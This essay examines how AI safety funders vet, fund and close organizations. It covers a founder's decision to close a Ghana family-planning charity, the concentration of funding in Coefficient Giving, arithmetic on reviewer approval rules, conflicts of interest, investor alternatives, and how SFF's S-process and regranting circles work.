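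Sarah Eustis-Guthrie has described facing this decision as a founder. She and her co-founder, Ben, started the Maternal Health Initiative through Ambitious Impact's program, to provide family planning to women in Ghana who had recently given birth. On an early visit to Accra, they were struck by how good access to contraception already was, and both left with a bad feeling. But they had found strong reasons to choose Ghana when comparing possible locations, and they didn't want to put too much weight on a gut feeling, so they continued. They saw how much access varied within the country only later, when they visited more rural regions.

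That fall the founders had so many doubts that they considered stopping. They decided that only a real program could settle the questions, and agreed to run one and reconsider in a year. The results of their postnatal care work arrived around Thanksgiving the following year. Health workers had found the program hard to carry out, and the effects were mixed at best. The founders eventually closed the charity. They had agreed on when to decide and that the two of them would do it, but Eustis-Guthrie doesn't mention any agreement on what result would be too low.

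She understood that a good strategy for starting charities will include many failures, but said she didn't believe it emotionally. She took the results personally. Friends from the same program were getting large grants, and she wondered, "is it the intervention or is it me?" She woke at night already thinking about the organization. She also didn't entirely trust the charity's advisers to tell her frankly if she was doing badly, which is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on advisers to recommend closure.

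The way charities are funded makes it harder to shut down a failing project. A business with a bad product loses customers, but a charity can continue as long as its donors are happy, even if the people it is meant to help are not. The problem is especially severe for AI safety charities, because most of the people they hope to protect have never heard of them and so can't complain.

Concern for staff gives a founder another reason to delay closing. About 50 people worked at Alvea over its lifetime, and many had left jobs or moved overseas to join. In Jóźwiak's article, Iona Lawrence of The Decelerator, which advises British charities on closing, says that chief executives often ask for help too late, when there may be no money left for decent severance pay. More than half of the organizations that call her helpline are already in conflict over scarce resources.

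Eustis-Guthrie found the burden easier to bear when she shared it with a co-founder and other people who ran charities. She also thinks founders would find it less painful to consider changing their program than closing. New Incentives, which pays families in Nigeria to vaccinate their children, began with cash payments meant to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. That program was going fairly well, but the charity's leaders didn't think it could grow much, so they switched to vaccination. A trial of the vaccination program went well, and New Incentives now has more than 3,000 employees.

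Discussing closure early doesn't commit an organization to it. Only about half of the charities that call The Decelerator about a possible closure close within a year. A funder could make that conversation easier by promising to pay the closing costs, $160,000 in the worked example, whenever the founder decides to stop. The founder would then have less reason to spend the last of the grant on a final attempt to save the organization.

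### Who should decide?

In the 2021 thread that An1lam started, one commenter cared most about being able to close harmful projects. The thread also suggested that a funder might gain this ability by advising founders as well as funding them, since founders are more likely to listen to someone who has done both. The more closely they work together, the more the funder's opinion will count in deciding whether to close.

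This is a good reason for funders to stay in touch after making a grant, but doing so lets them influence only founders who want to listen. One governance consultant, who has worked with more than 50 mission-driven teams, recalled recommending about a dozen times that an organization or program be closed. Only one client took the recommendation seriously. The consultant thought boards should make the decision, and should be more distant from the founder than is usual in effective altruism.

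Another participant in that debate preferred to trust the people running the project, since closing it usually goes against their interests, and worried more about funders who give up too soon. That is a good reason to believe a founder who wants to close, but not one who wants to continue, since continuing usually serves her interests. A board could let the founder close for any reason, but ask for evidence from someone else before agreeing to continue.

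## Does it matter that a few funders do most of the vetting?

A founder turned down by one funder can try another, but only a handful of AI safety funders have much money. Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* gave these rough estimates at the start of November 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No, but has open calls |
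| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | No |
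| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Four of the five |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The drop depends mostly on the 2026 sums for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, which advises large donors. Without those two sums, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 71%. By November, the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants, and Longview had taken down the page with its $200 million target. The totals also count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and include some money that doesn't go to AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI in 2025.

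The funders share donors, too. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is an early donor to Lightcone Commons, a new platform for dividing up grants. Different people make the decisions, though, so one funder may still support an organization that another has refused.

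Coefficient Giving has no monopoly on first grants, because a founder with her own idea can apply directly to six other funders. Together, those six expect to give about $142 million this year, enough for more than 900 seed grants of $150,000 if they funded nothing else. Coefficient Giving's call for founders, Project Tailwind, starts at $200,000, the most BlueDot gives as a seed grant, and goes up to $200 million or more. Coefficient Giving's judgement matters most when an organization wants to grow, and it turned down Coordinal at that stage.

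### Independent judgement and shared outlooks

Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve 20% of harmful projects and wrongly refuse 20% of good ones. If they judge independently, the outcome depends heavily on how many of them have to agree, but that number makes no difference if they share an outlook and always reach the same verdict.

| Rule | Harmful projects funded, independent reviewers | Good projects refused, independent reviewers | Either mistake, one shared outlook |
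|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 49% | 1% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 1% | 49% | 20% |

The lenient rule in the top row helps founders who can apply to three separate funders, including founders with harmful projects. A single gatekeeper removes those extra chances, which is the argument for having one if the unilateralist's curse is the main worry.

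But a gatekeeper's mistakes can affect a whole type of work. Suppose ten good campaign groups apply to one funder, which has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing each. If its errors are independent, it refuses two groups on average, and all ten about one time in ten million. If the errors all come from a mistaken view of campaigning, the average is still two, but one time in five it refuses all ten and the field may end up with no campaign groups. With three funders whose views are independent, the chance that all of them make this mistake is under 1%.

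It is hard to say how independent the funders are of one another. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a field that grew up around a few organizations and one blog, with close ties to its major donors, and reports the criticism that it is a "near-monoculture". In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has helped choose SFF's grants four times, warns that large regranting organizations tend to be conservative and make correlated mistakes. Neither source measures how often funders agree.

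A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval only from the person investigating it and one other person. If those two people judged independently and each had the error rates above, they would fund 4% of harmful projects and refuse 36% of good ones. For colleagues who work from the same strategy, both rates are probably closer to 20%.

### What applicants and reviewers complain about

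Applicants often complain about slow decisions and, like Arkose, about refusals with little explanation. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by someone who had just helped choose SFF's grants, says applicants to its annual round wait five months for a decision. SFF told its reviewers, whom it calls recommenders, to expect 30 hours of work. One task was to spend an hour rating their interest in 150 to 200 applications, about 20 seconds each. The recommender who wrote the post thought he had read no application in full.

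Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications. Over 30 hours, that still leaves only 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for any meetings. Ashkie also pointed out that SFF had approved over $8 million in faster grants that April and May, and argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications.

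Other funders are quicker. BlueDot decides on seed grants in about four weeks, the new GTR AI Safety Fund aims to respond within 21 days, and Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its calls for training programs and similar work. Coefficient Giving also says it will keep refusing many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, so a refusal doesn't always mean it thought the project was bad.

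Policy advocates complain that funders prefer research, partly because many grantmakers used to be researchers. The clearest recent example, though ambiguous, comes from Oliver Habryka, who told Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, that SFF suddenly blocked its fast grants to all advocacy organizations in 2026. About 25 groups had expected the money, and he guessed that $3 million to $10 million was delayed. Habryka helped design SFF's process and has since launched Lightcone Commons, so he has an interest in how the two compare.

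The company behind SFF says it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. Both reasons concern harm, but a funder that reviews harm carefully and one that is prejudiced against advocacy can refuse the same groups. An outsider would need to see the specific concern about each group to tell the difference.

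Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, isn't well placed to support some areas and organizations. It says that, partly for this reason, it can typically point other donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the field. The field therefore loses a lot when its biggest donor can't fund something.

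Founders may also change their plans to suit whoever has money. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organizations, and that this discouraged people from founding them. In the same discussion, Habryka argued that AI companies pull the field towards the skills they want to hire for, because they have the most money and the most prestigious jobs. Both were giving their impressions, but if they are right, some of the worst false rejections never appear in funders' records, because the founders expected to be rejected and didn't apply.

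Habryka also complained that Coefficient Giving's staff no longer publish much of their thinking, which would make such guesses less accurate. Project Tailwind's public list of wanted projects helps, though it steers founders even more directly.

Conflicts of interest are easier to document. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's program on AI risks, so the foundation is badly placed to judge a group that wants to slow OpenAI down. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has accepted some of the criticism of his investment, but argues that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway and that his investments pay for his giving.

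In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that their policy grants don't affect their own wealth. Astralis goes further in one respect by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees.

### Founders who turn to investors

Philanthropists can agree that a project is dangerous and still not stop it, because its founders might raise money from investors instead. Kidd advises founders to talk to investors whenever they have a plausible way to earn revenue, and ordinary venture capitalists rarely ask whether a company might do more harm than good.

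If philanthropic reviewers refuse a share c of harmful projects, and a share v of those go ahead with investors' money, the reviewers stop only

c × (1 − v)

A tool that speeds up AI training has obvious customers, so perhaps 90% of the refused founders could find an investor. With the 80% catch rate from the earlier examples, the reviewers would then stop only 8% of these projects. A campaign to change a law has no product to attract investors. If 5% of refused campaigns found other money, the reviewers would still stop 76%. Other funding therefore weakens vetting most for capabilities spillover and only slightly for the reputational and political harms that worry people about advocacy.

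The other safeguards are also weaker when a company is funded by investors instead of grants. Investors pay in stages and sit on boards, but they mostly look for growth, and fast-growing sales to AI companies would persuade them to invest more. They close companies that lose money, but a harmful company may be profitable. Founders who never took a grant also haven't agreed to a grant's conditions on publication.

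So funding a risky start-up with strict conditions can be safer than refusing it. Suppose the conditions would halve the expected harm from a project. Leaving aside the cost of the grant, refusal prevents more harm only if fewer than half of refused founders would go ahead anyway. The conditions would have to stay in force after later investment, though, and the founders with the best commercial prospects have the least reason to accept them.

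Investors who care about AI risk could fill part of the gap. Halcyon Futures offers nonprofit seed grants of up to $3 million and investments of up to $5 million, or sometimes much more, so it can support founders of both nonprofits and companies. It reports 30 organizations and companies launched and $500 million in later funding. Those figures measure growth, and Halcyon doesn't seem to have published how it screens for harm or how many founders it has refused. Seldon Lab, an incubator on Kidd's list for founders, is much smaller; SFF recommended $53,000 for it in 2025. Surplus, Chen's program, has founders pitch to investors and philanthropists together, which at least lets a philanthropist raise a concern before an investor commits.

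Coefficient Giving may become the largest investor of this kind. The Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient Giving expects its investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. That would extend harm review to more companies, but it would also give more influence to the funder that already has the most say over which organizations in the field get started. None of these investors can stop a founder from taking an ordinary investor's money, and founders who dislike their questions have good reason to take it.

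### How the S-process works

SFF's S-process (short for "simulation process") lets several people with different views direct money without first agreeing with each other. It runs roughly like this:

1. Founders apply and ask for a Speculation Grant, a small, fast payment. About 40 people can approve one, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. An approval guarantees entry to the main round.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each organization, showing how much good the next dollar would do as its total funding rises.
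3. The recommenders read each other's notes, argue and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much to rely on each.
5. Software hands out the money about $1,000 at a time. Each payment goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, who passes it to the organization at the top of his or her own list.
6. The funder sees the result, makes final changes and decides how much to give.

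The *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process is meant to favor things that at least one recommender is excited to fund. Suppose three recommenders each rate a research group at 5. Ana rates a campaign group at 9, Ben rates it at 1, and Carla rates it at 0 because she thinks its campaign would do harm. A committee that averaged the scores would prefer the research group, by 5 to 3.3, but in the S-process Ana's share of the money goes to the campaign group. Carla can withhold her own share, but to block Ana's she has to persuade Ana, or persuade the funder to trust Ana less.

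This protects unusual projects but doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. Speculation Grants are even more exposed to it. If all 40 people who can make these grants independently reviewed a harmful application, and each had a 3% chance of wrongly approving it, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of them approved it. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had already received a Speculation Grant. Most of these grants are small, which limits the damage.

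In 2026 the company that runs SFF added its own check. It asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, then decided which grants to refuse to handle (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). The opinions weren't binding, although early messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for that error and said the round as a whole had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

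A panel like this can notice a danger that one enthusiastic recommender missed. But only four of its members agreed to be named, and three of those four received SFF recommendations in 2025. They know the field well, but they may also be competing with the applicants for money. Lightcone Commons also uses the S-process, but its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations. A middle course would be to let one recommender's support be enough unless another describes a specific way the project could do serious harm, in which case the project would need a second supporter.

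The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes unusually detailed results. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommendations, split among three groups of recommenders and a simulated group that averages everyone's curves. Encode, an advocacy group, got $504,000 from one group and $12,000 from another. SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, got $77,000 from the first of these groups and $1,423,000 from the second.

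These gaps overstate the disagreement, because once one group has funded an organization generously, the other groups see less value in giving it more. Conflicts of interest can also distort the figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $46,000 from a six-person group that included two of the institute's leaders, who would normally have had to recuse themselves, and $1,561,000 from another group.

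No one seems to have systematically checked what the grants achieved. The critical recommender guessed that SFF's decisions produced more than half the value a better system could have produced with the same budget.

The S-process also makes later supervision harder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a foundation can offer money in return for a promise and assign someone to follow the organization for years. A recommender who serves for a few months can do neither. A reply to the post said that three to six recommenders usually return each year, and that paid staff and the people who approve Speculation Grants provide some continuity. This continuity helps preserve knowledge, but nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether an organization has met a criterion for shutting down.

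### Regrantors and funding circles

Manifund's regranting is simpler. A donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who picks a project from Manifund's public listings or finds one elsewhere. Manifund then makes its usual legal check and can pay within days. This is the lenient rule again, since one person's approval is enough. The main protections are small sums and public proposals. By November 2026, Manifund had directed about $7 million that year to some 167 projects, an average of $42,000. It has publicized successes such as Timaeus but has not published a comparable list of grants that failed or did harm.

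Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which distributed $1 million in 2026. It received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects got money. Following up on the endorsed projects that did not get funding would give some evidence about whether the process rejected projects that deserved it.

In Catalyze Impact's funding circle, donors who can give at least $15,000 a year see three to six proposals in each round. They spend two to ten hours on a round, then either make their own decisions or defer to independent regrantors with more expertise, with no obligation to give. Several donors can split a seed grant, so no single donor has to be confident enough to fund all of it.

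But most proposals come from Catalyze's own incubation program, so every donor sees a list the same few people have already selected. If several donors defer to the same regrantor, there are fewer independent judgements than donors. Catalyze doesn't seem to have published how much the circle has given or how often its members disagreed.
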